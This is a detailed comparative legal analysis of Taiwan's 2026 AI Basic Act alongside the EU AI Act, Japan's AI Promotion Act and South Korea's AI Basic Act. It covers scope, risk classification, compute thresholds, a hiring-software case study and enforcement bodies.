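# Taiwan's AI Basic Act compared with the AI laws of the EU, Japan and South Korea

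## What the four laws are and whom they bind

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act sets out in 20 articles how the government is to promote artificial intelligence (AI) and limit its risks. It took effect on 14 January 2026. Some official English pages call it the Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act. The European Union, South Korea and Japan passed general AI laws in 2024 and 2025. All four laws cover AI across the whole economy, but they differ greatly in whom they bind and what they require. A company that sells an AI hiring tool in Germany has to prepare for a long list of duties under the EU law. Almost nothing in Taiwan's Basic Act is addressed to the same company, which has to watch what the labour ministry does there.

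Much of that difference comes from the type of law. A framework law, often called a basic act in East Asia, sets principles and leaves most of the binding detail to rules that it instructs government bodies to make. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national legislation, and states companies' duties in its text. A law's title doesn't reliably show which type it is. South Korea's law is called a basic act but imposes duties on companies, backed by fines, while Japan's works much like a framework law without having "basic act" in its title.

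### How each law came about

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), Taiwan's cabinet-level body for research policy, began drafting the Act in 2024 and announced a draft on 15 July. In 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) took over the bill and began developing a risk classification for other ministries to use, according to its *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. Several legislators also made their own proposals, and from April 2025 the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, held public hearings and review meetings. The cabinet approved its bill in August 2025. Parliament passed the Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on promulgation three weeks later. Although MODA had managed the bill in its last year, Article 2 of the official text, the Presidential Office's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), makes the NSTC the central authority.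 Other ministries and agencies handle matters in their own fields, and these sector regulators are responsible for most of the rule-making.

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the oldest of the four laws and by far the longest, with 113 articles plus annexes. The European Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has already changed some of those stages.

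South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The vote came during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law, but Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, describes overwhelming support from both parties. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, eight days after Taiwan's. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list (2026) shows 43 numbered articles and three inserted ones. The Assembly amended the law before it took effect. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), dates the amendment to 30 December 2025, with some parts in force from 22 January 2026 and the rest, including measures to spread AI in the public sector, from 21 July.

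Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The chapters on a national AI plan and on a strategic headquarters under the prime minister needed a cabinet order to take effect, and the Act was fully in force on 1 September, according to the OECD. Ten of its 28 articles concern only the headquarters.

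### What counts as AI

Taiwan and the EU define AI in much the same way. Under Taiwan's Article 3, AI is a system capable of operating autonomously that takes input or senses its surroundings and uses machine learning and algorithms to produce outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, affect physical or virtual environments. Article 3(1) of the EU Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers the same kinds of output, objective and environment. It also says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Taiwan's text doesn't mention this, but the omission changes little because adaptiveness is optional under the EU definition.

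The two definitions could differ in the methods they cover. The EU definition specifies no technique, only that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and the Digital Omnibus expressly lists symbolic AI and expert systems among the technologies for which the EU approves testing bodies. Taiwan's wording includes machine learning, so a strict reading would exclude an expert system whose rules people wrote by hand, though a Taiwanese regulator may well choose a looser one. The EU definition is also open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying it mechanically, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

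South Korea's act defines AI and uses that definition to define an AI system. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), AI is the "electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. An AI system is an AI-based system that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given objective, with varying autonomy and adaptability. This is close to the EU definition. ITIF, a Washington think tank, considers this too broad in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and wants the Assembly to narrow the term to systems that create new governance problems.

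Japan's law defines AI mainly as a technology rather than as a system. In the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), "AI-related technology" means the technology needed to reproduce human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, together with the information-processing systems that use it. That suits an Act about funding research. The definition would be too vague to serve as a basis for fines, but neither Japan nor Taiwan uses its definition that way, and vagueness matters little to a company when none of its duties depend on the definition.

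### Who owes the duties

Nearly every operative article of Taiwan's Act begins with "the government" or a named part of it. The government must promote AI education, budget for AI, open up data, help people who lose their jobs to AI and review its own laws. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) must produce a risk framework, and sector regulators must write risk-based rules that follow it. The seven principles in Article 4, which include transparency, privacy and accountability, are also for the government to follow when it promotes AI, and MODA's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* presents them that way.

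Article 5 comes closest to imposing a duty on business. It applies only once a sector regulator, after consulting MODA, finds an AI product or system to be a high-risk application. The product must then carry clear precautions or warnings, presumably provided by the company that makes or sells it, though the article doesn't specify who is responsible. The Act places tighter duties on government bodies that use AI in their work or services. Under Article 19, they must assess the risks, plan their response and set usage rules or internal controls. The Act will affect private companies through sector rules that have yet to be issued. Until then, companies remain subject to the laws that already applied to them, which Article 1 leaves in place.

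Japan's law covers more people and requires less of them. Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in their business. They are to "endeavor" to become more efficient through AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Research institutes and ordinary citizens have weaker responsibilities: citizens are to endeavor to deepen their understanding of AI and to cooperate. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, singles out the business duty to cooperate. What a business must do to cooperate depends on the measures the government adopts.

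In South Korea the duties fall on two types of "AI business operator". Development operators develop and provide AI, while utilisation operators offer products or services that use AI supplied by another business. The lawyer Lee (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, gives the example of an online shop that becomes a utilisation operator by connecting an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot. A company does not become a utilisation operator merely because its staff summarise internal documents with a chatbot.

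The EU uses different categories. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. If a German hospital buys a diagnostic tool from an American maker, the maker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A European firm that brings the tool onto the EU market is the importer. Distributors also have their own duties, as do manufacturers who build AI into their products. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, also count as providers. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns against equating the two Korean categories with the EU's provider and deployer, since a provider or a deployer could be either kind of Korean operator. For example, Lee's online shop builds someone else's model into its own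 system, so it may well be a provider in the EU, but in South Korea it is on the utilisation side.

### The bank with its own AI

The Korean wording has produced a dispute over what it means to "provide" AI. If a bank builds an AI model and uses it to decide who gets a loan, it is unclear whether the bank provides AI to anybody. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this case at a seminar on 16 November 2026 (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, ZDNet Korea). The bank could argue that it provides customers with a loan and uses the AI only internally. On that reading, it is neither a development operator, because it supplies its AI to nobody, nor a utilisation operator, because no other business supplied the AI.

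This would be a strange result, because the Act specifically lists loan assessment as high-impact AI, the class of uses that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. If the bank had bought the same model from a vendor, at least the vendor would be an operator with duties. The gap would also affect applicants, who might never learn that an AI had screened their applications and so would have little reason to contest the outcome or seek redress. Kang claimed only that the text leaves room to argue that in-house AI is exempt, and that lawmakers should close this gap.

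The Act's separate term "affected person" supports a decent case against the bank's reading. It means someone whose life, safety or basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects, and a rejected borrower fits that description far better than the colleagues of an employee who summarises memos. But because the term covers only people affected by AI *products* or *services*, the bank can repeat its argument there. The EU's definition of "putting into service" avoids the problem by including the supply of a system "for own use in the Union", so a bank that develops its own loan model and uses it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. In Taiwan the question cannot arise under the Basic Act, which puts no such duty on banks. The financial regulator will have to address it when writing its rules.

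### Companies abroad

The EU Act applies to providers who place systems or models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. *Article 2*, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if the output of their system "is used in the Union". The Act therefore applies to a firm in Taipei that scores job applicants for a client in Paris, even if the software never runs on a computer in Europe.

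South Korea's test looks to effects. The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains. Some foreign operators with no address or office in the country must also appoint a domestic representative to deal with the government for them. The US Commerce Department's guide for exporters, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

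- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- at least one million Korean users a day, on average over the last three months of the year

The first threshold includes revenue from all sources, so a large company can meet it with a small AI business. A company below all three thresholds may still need a representative if the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which enforces the Act, has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation.

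Neither Japan's Act nor Taiwan's has a clause on whether it applies outside the country. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, foreign companies doing AI business in Japan should expect the Act to apply to them, though the only duty this creates is the duty to cooperate. In Taiwan, whether foreign companies are covered will depend on the reach of each sector regulator's own laws.

### Military use and research

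The EU Act does not apply to AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. According to NYCU, a Taiwanese university that tracks AI laws, South Korea similarly excludes AI developed or used solely for national defence or security and leaves the details to presidential decree. Japan and Taiwan have no military clause. This matters little in Japan, and the Act's principles describe AI as important for national security. In Taiwan it leaves a minor uncertainty, because the duty to assess risks in Article 19 applies to "the government" without exception, which on a plain reading includes the defence ministry.

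The EU's law exempts research more broadly than Taiwan's does. It excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, and free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or transparency rules. Article 17 of Taiwan's Act has a research exemption that also excludes real-world testing, but it lifts only the government's task of settling who is liable for high-risk AI and how victims are compensated. The rest of the Act has no research exemption, but it has less need of one because it places few duties on researchers.

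### What applies when

KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* gives 2 August 2026 as the original general starting date of the EU's AI Act. The Digital Omnibus kept that date for much of the Act but postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

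Taiwan's main deadline applies to government bodies. Article 18 gives them until January 2028, two years after the Act took effect, to review their laws and administrative measures and to enact, amend or repeal provisions as needed to remove conflicts with the Act and fill gaps. In the meantime, where existing law doesn't cover an issue, the sector regulator consults the NSTC and interprets the law in line with the Act. If both keep to schedule, Taiwan's sector rules and the EU's first high-risk duties should arrive within weeks of each other.

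| Date | Law | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | EU | General provisions and first prohibitions |
| 4 June 2025 | Japan | Most provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 1 September 2025 | Japan | Remaining chapters, on the AI plan and headquarters |
| 14 January 2026 | Taiwan | Whole Act |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea | Act and part of its first amendment, with a grace period of at least a year for most investigations and fines |
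| 21 July 2026 | South Korea | Rest of the amendment |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | General starting date, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
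| January 2028 | Taiwan | Deadline for the government to adjust its laws and measures |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | EU | Final deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

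## How each law sorts AI by risk and what duties follow

The high-risk duties in that timetable apply only to AI in a particular class, and the four laws differ in whether and how they classify AI. The EU and South Korea list sensitive uses in their statutes and make companies check their own products against those lists. Taiwan gives its ministries a common procedure and lets them decide how to classify AI, while Japan has no risk classes.

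### Taiwan's four steps

MODA published version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Classification Framework* (人工智慧風險分類框架) on 7 July 2026, so earlier commentary that Taiwan has no such framework is out of date. Sector regulators must follow its four steps when they write AI rules for their fields. The framework covers only civilian uses. Tseng and Cheng note in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that the framework does not directly bind private companies.

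A regulator first lists the uses of AI in its sector, including those it expects soon. For each use, it records the system's purpose, its technology and who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by it. It then takes each use through the remaining steps separately. A chatbot that gives out a bank's opening hours and a tool that sets credit limits need separate assessments, even if both use the same language model.

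The second step is to check the use against 20 types of risk in three groups.

| Group | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the system itself | Security vulnerabilities; lack of transparency; behaviour that departs from human intentions and social values; dangerous capabilities, such as deception; privacy violations; infringement of intellectual property; unfair discrimination; false or misleading information |
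| Problems in operation and human use | Over-reliance; loss of human autonomy; illegal content; fraud and deepfakes; cyberattacks; AI agents that exceed their authority |
| Effects on society and the environment | Unbalanced competition between companies or states; concentration of power and benefits; inequality and worse jobs; damage to the value of human creative work; environmental harm; cognitive warfare (organised manipulation of public debate and elections) |

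The regulator marks each type of risk as present, absent or not applicable. The third group of risks is hard to assess this way. A financial regulator can test a credit-scoring tool for discrimination, but it will struggle to judge from that one tool whether computing power is concentrated in a few companies. MODA plans to review the list regularly, and regulators must also look out for risks that are not on it.

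At the third step the regulator decides whether the use is high-risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm to any of six interests: national security, people's basic rights, life, property, social order and the environment. The regulator doesn't take into account how far existing laws, administrative measures or technical safeguards reduce the risk. Software that helps hospitals diagnose strokes could well be high-risk on this test, however thoroughly the health authorities already vet it, because a missed stroke can kill.

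The test is broad: it has no minimum probability, and MODA's examples of serious harm even include data centres whose energy use affects national emissions targets. Classification therefore depends heavily on what each regulator considers serious, and two ministries could easily classify similar uses differently. They must consult MODA first, which should reduce some of the differences. A regulator may also decide that it is too early to tell, in which case it must monitor the use, collect data and feedback, and assess it again in the next round.

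Existing safeguards come back in at the fourth step. The regulator rates how well they cover each risk and fills the gaps in proportion to the danger. It also has to consider what the sector would lose by not using AI. Its options include:

- helping industry to write standards and codes of conduct, and favouring companies that adopt them in government procurement
- offering self-assessment checklists, training and a single contact point for small companies
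- demanding documents from companies, or making them tell users about AI and disclose AI-generated content
- requiring approval before use, with impact assessments, outside audits, event logs or complaint channels
- restricting or prohibiting the use

Regulators can combine these measures and need not start with the mildest. They can prohibit a use only if it threatens one of the harms in Article 5, such as harm to life or national security, and current techniques cannot control the risk. They must also impose the prohibition under their own sector's laws.

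Even where existing safeguards are adequate, a product found to be high-risk must carry the precautions or warnings that Article 5 requires, and the government must settle questions of liability and compensation. Under MODA's framework, regulators are to require the warning from the businesses they oversee, which Article 5 does not specify. A medical device that is already tightly regulated could therefore need a new warning label without its maker taking on any other new duty.

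### The EU's classes

EU legislators have already done most of the work that Taiwan assigns to its ministries. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The new ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material consists of two prohibitions, listed as points (ba) and (bb) in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

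High-risk systems rank below the banned practices, and a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside checks under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or it may be intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within those areas count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it under conditions in the Act.

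The provider classifies the system by its intended purpose before putting it on the market. Under the Act, that purpose is the use described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider therefore has some control over its product's class, but only by giving up customers who want to use it for a listed purpose.

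An exemption covers Annex III systems that do little to influence a decision. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
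- prepares for an assessment without making one

Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify under the first condition, but software that marks documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because it evaluates the evidence. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into modules that look harmless, since the Commission would assess the combination, including a group of AI agents working together.

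Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system for human oversight, accuracy and security. Before selling the system, they must check that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, they do this check themselves. Among other duties, deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system and inform the people it helps to make decisions about, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

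Some of these duties may not apply to AI systems in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already provides equivalent protection.

Transparency duties apply to certain systems whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must disclose that chatbots are AI and mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, while deployers must disclose deepfakes. The Act imposes almost no duties for the remaining systems, such as spam filters.

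### South Korea's overlapping tracks

South Korea regulates high-impact AI, generative AI and very large models, and one product can fall into more than one category. High-impact AI must belong to one of ten listed fields, or to another that the government adds by decree. The fields in CSET's translation resemble the EU's areas, though South Korea also lists the safe management of nuclear materials and facilities. The field depends on where the AI is used, not on the company's industry. A car parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is in the hiring field, as the Seoul lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026) explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*.

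AI in a listed field qualifies only if its effect is also significant under MSIT's guidelines. Significance depends on the scope, severity and frequency of the risk, the consequences of a malfunction and how much people actually intervene. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the guidelines as interpretive and not legally binding.

Operators must carry out this review before they offer a product, and they can ask MSIT to confirm the result. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out what follows if the AI is high-impact. The operator must:

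- run a plan for managing risks
- prepare explanations of the AI's results, with the main criteria and an outline of the training data
- protect users
- put people in charge of supervising the system
- keep records of these measures for five years

It must publish the main points, except trade secrets, on its website or premises. Operators need only make an effort to assess the effect on basic rights, but government agencies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

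A utilisation operator that doesn't significantly change an AI system's functions can rely on the developer's plans, but it must still arrange human supervision and keep its own records. Lee Keun-woo (2026) explains in *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* that a company probably remains a utilisation operator if it adds prompts and document search to a general model. If it trains the model further and turns it into a loan-screening tool, it becomes a development operator.

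The duties for generative AI concern transparency. Operators must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and they must label its output. The duty to tell users in advance also applies to high-impact AI. Ordinary output can be labelled with a machine-readable mark, but deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognise. Exceptions apply where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

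These duties look simple, but they have raised the most questions. Jo (2026), in the Electronic Times article *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*, reports that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact status. These figures don't show how many products companies have classed as high-impact. One complaint was that an operator who chooses an invisible watermark must still state at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content, which removes much of the reason for choosing it. A bill before the National Assembly would have developers add machine-readable marks and utilisation operators add visible ones. On high-impact status, the Hanyang University law professor Sun Ji-won told Jo that people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant" effect is, and that binding law should settle the criteria.

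### Japan's guidelines

Japan's AI Promotion Act doesn't classify AI by risk. Article 13 requires the national government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, and the government adopted them in December 2025. Companies also have the more practical *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first issued in 2024, before the Act. These set out ten principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and explain what they mean for developers, providers and business users of AI. They recommend that companies match their precautions to the risk, but each company decides what the risk is and whether to follow the advice.

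Japan's law has no official risk categories, so companies cannot misclassify their AI systems under it. Buyers who want documentation or testing cannot point to a category, so they have to negotiate for these or rely on laws about particular products.

### Very large models

The classes so far depend on how people use AI, which works poorly for general-purpose models because their developers can't foresee every use. The EU therefore regulates these models separately. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. There are some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

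The EU presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total. South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is also a total, although the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) wrongly describes it as a speed, in operations per second.

A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numerical values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need

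6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Consider a model trained with five times the computing power of the EU threshold, which is half of South Korea's threshold. In the EU, its provider would have to notify the Commission and meet the extra duties, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. In South Korea, the model would not fall under the large-model rules, though a chatbot built on it would still need notices and labels.

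Even with ten times as much computation, the model might not fall under the Korean rules. According to Shin & Kim, Article 24 of the enforcement decree also requires that the model use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect basic rights widely and significantly. If a model meets all three conditions, its operator must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, set up a risk-management system and send the results to MSIT. In January 2026, MSIT believed that no model anywhere met the test (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), but that assessment doesn't cover models released since. The extra conditions also make the Korean test harder to apply than the EU's, because effects on rights are harder to establish than the amount of computation.

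Taiwan and Japan have no compute threshold. Taiwan's list includes dangerous capabilities, such as deception or acquiring resources autonomously, but a sector regulator would consider them only when assessing a use of AI in its own field. The procedure has no step for assessing a general-purpose model by itself.

### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A private employer buys it, and a recruiter looks at the ranking and makes the final choice.

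| Law | Who classifies the software | Class | Vendor's main duties | Employer's main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Vendor, as provider | High-risk | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, design for human oversight | Competent oversight; informing applicants |
| South Korea | Vendor, who may ask MSIT to confirm | Probably high-impact | Risk, explanation and user-protection plans; supervision; records; advance notice | Usually none if it only uses the software in-house |
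| Japan | Nobody | None | Cooperation with government measures; voluntary guidelines | The same |
| Taiwan | Labour ministry, after consulting MODA | Open | Warning if high-risk, plus any duties in later rules | Any duties in later rules |

The result is clearest in the EU. The Commission's draft gives almost the same software, with recommendations that recruiters can override, as an example of a high-risk system. Human involvement doesn't change the risk class because it doesn't change the software's intended purpose. The exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply, because the ranking shapes the decision and evaluating candidates from their personal data is profiling. A simpler tool that only converted CVs to a common format could be exempt.

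In South Korea, much depends on how far the recruiter relies on the ranking software. Jie reports that in January 2026 the ministry took high-impact AI to mean fully automated systems and thought that no domestic service qualified. On that view, the ranking software would not be high-impact AI. Lee Keun-woo reads the guidelines differently. He argues that a tool that corrects typing errors in CVs merely assists people, while one that scores and ranks applicants in effect decides who is rejected. In his view, a recruiter's name on the approval form is unlikely to change that if the recruiter just copies the ranking. Kang, the lawyer who raised the case of the bank, was less definite at the same November seminar. Kim reports that he said one has to establish how much the AI's score influenced the result, and that the criteria for this should be clearer.

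Lee's reading fits the statute better, since the statute's definition of high-impact AI doesn't mention full automation. But it creates a problem for the vendor, who must classify the software before selling it and can't know how carefully each customer's recruiters will consider its output. The EU avoids this problem by classifying the software only by its intended purpose.

The applicant may also learn less in South Korea. Lee Keun-woo explains that an employer that uses purchased hiring software only in-house normally counts as a user, so it has no operator duties. The vendor must notify its users, in this case the employer. The applicant is an "affected person" under the Act, but the Act does not require these notices to reach her.

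Japan's AI Promotion Act adds almost nothing to the laws that already apply to hiring, such as the ban on sex discrimination in recruitment.

Taiwan's labour ministry would first record the software as a use of AI in its field. It would probably list discrimination, lack of transparency, privacy and over-reliance as risks. MODA's framework lists systematic unequal treatment in recruitment as an example of serious harm to basic rights, so a high-risk finding is plausible. However, MODA describes its examples as hypothetical and leaves the regulator to judge each use.

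The recruiter's role is uncertain here too. When the ministry judges severity, it must ignore existing laws, administrative measures and technical safeguards, and a recruiter's review of the ranking is not obviously any of these. If the ministry treats the review as a safeguard, it will ignore the review and reach much the same result as the EU. If it treats the review as part of the use itself, it will have to determine, as in South Korea, how much the recruiter really decides. The first approach fits the procedure better, because it is in the fourth step that the ministry considers whether precautions work.

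At that step the ministry would find that the Employment Service Act already forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as age, sex and disability. That law only partly covers the risk, because a rejected applicant can rarely tell why software ranked her low. The ministry could respond with an industry code, a duty to inform applicants or audits before use. If it also found the software high-risk, the product would have to carry the warning, which the recruiter would see but the applicant might not. Article 19 already requires a government agency that uses the same software for its own hiring to assess the risks, even before the ministry acts.

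## Who supervises AI and what happens when rules are broken

Taiwan's Basic Act contains no penalties. If a vendor left the required warning off its hiring software, the labour ministry would have to find a sanction in one of its own laws. The EU and South Korean AI laws include fines, though of very different sizes, while Japan relies on investigation and advice.

### Taiwan's division of labour

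Although the NSTC is the central authority, it has little to enforce. It advises sector regulators where existing law leaves a gap, and it provides the secretariat for a national committee. City and county governments are the local authorities. MODA helps other ministries turn its risk framework into rules and must provide or recommend tools for testing AI. Sector regulators enforce those rules using their powers under other laws. For example, the Ministry of Health and Welfare supervises AI in health care, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. According to the law firm Lee and Li in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), no agency has a leading role in enforcement.

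One product can involve several of these bodies. Before regulating software that diagnoses strokes, for example, the health ministry may have to consult MODA on whether the software is high-risk, the NSTC on gaps in existing law and the data protection authority on patients' data. The Act makes the health ministry responsible for the result but doesn't specify what happens if one of the other bodies objects.

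Taiwan's politicians disagreed about which agency should lead. The cabinet moved the bill from the NSTC to MODA, but parliament named the NSTC as the central authority. *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations* reports that legislators produced as many as 14 alternative versions. Critics also questioned whether the act should name an authority so early, and whether a basic act should penalise AI developers or users at all. Both agencies told legislators that some provisions were inadvisable, but the opposition parties had a majority and kept the disputed clauses.

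Each agency had a reasonable claim. The NSTC drafted the original bill and already deals with research policy across the government. MODA has more practical means of supervision, including a centre that evaluates AI products. The choice matters little to most companies, whose main regulator is neither agency, but it matters more to the ministries, which now have to consult both. Chuang and Kuo warn that this split could make responsibilities harder to define in practice.

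### The premier's committee

Taiwan's Act makes the National AI Strategy Special Committee responsible for coordinating and overseeing AI affairs nationally, but doesn't authorize it to inspect companies or give them orders. The premier convenes the committee, whose members include experts, ministers, local leaders and representatives of industry and civic groups. It must meet at least once a year, hold extra meetings in emergencies and adopt national guidelines for AI development.

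The cabinet announced the committee on 21 May 2026, and it first met on 23 June. Premier Cho Jung-tai told the members that Taiwan's strategic goal was "sovereign AI" (Lu, *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議 卓榮泰：積極建構「主權AI」*, 2026). The term means a national AI capability that Taiwan controls itself. The committee chose to demonstrate it in education, health care, finance and justice (Central News Agency, *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法*, 2026).

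This agenda is more about promoting AI than supervising it. Critics had already complained that the committee would duplicate existing work. The complaint has some merit, because a cabinet group has coordinated digital law across ministries since April 2023. But the new committee has a wider membership, including local governments and people from outside the government.

The premier has also set deadlines for the government's own use of AI. Agencies at all levels had to complete their risk assessments by July 2026 and must put internal control rules in place within a year, according to Chung's *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* (2026).

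### Sector rules so far

The labour ministry's guidelines on AI at work are an early example of how the system is starting to operate. MODA's deputy minister, Hou Yi-hsiu, said in October 2026 that they would cover recruitment, appraisal, staff monitoring and decisions about whom to lay off. She described them as general principles without mandatory penalties for now, and hoped companies would include them in their internal policies (Lin, 2026, *侯宜秀預告職場AI指引，招募、監控與資遣列入規畫*).

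Hou expected the guidelines that same month, but on 2 December the labour ministry gave parliament a new date of 15 December. Labour minister Hung Sun-han said the guidelines would follow the risk framework and that the ministry was checking the final version with the people and groups concerned, according to 報新聞's *薪資揭露修法草案年底前公布 勞動部AI指引12月中出爐* (2026). Legislator Lin Shu-fen, worried about biased screening and worker surveillance, asked the ministry to keep reviewing the guidelines after publication.

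The Financial Supervisory Commission, Taiwan's financial regulator, issued AI guidelines in June 2024, before the Act existed. These too are administrative guidance. The commission encourages industry associations to include the main points in their own rules, and advises firms whose association has no such rules to follow the guidelines directly.

Neither set of guidelines creates new fines, and binding rules may take longer. In September 2026, NSTC deputy head Su Chen-kang said the government would take two years after the Act's passage to set up risk management and data governance for AI (Hsieh, 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*). This timeline roughly matches the January 2028 deadline for adjusting existing law.

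### Supervisors in the EU, South Korea and Japan

The EU divides supervision by type of product. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, so a German authority has the main responsibility for a hiring tool sold in Germany. A board of member-state representatives helps keep national practice consistent, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to risks from particular models.

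South Korea gives more power to one ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). MSIT writes the guidelines, answers companies' questions, investigates suspected breaches and orders corrections. It also promotes the AI industry. The National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the president, sits above MSIT and sets AI policy for the whole government.

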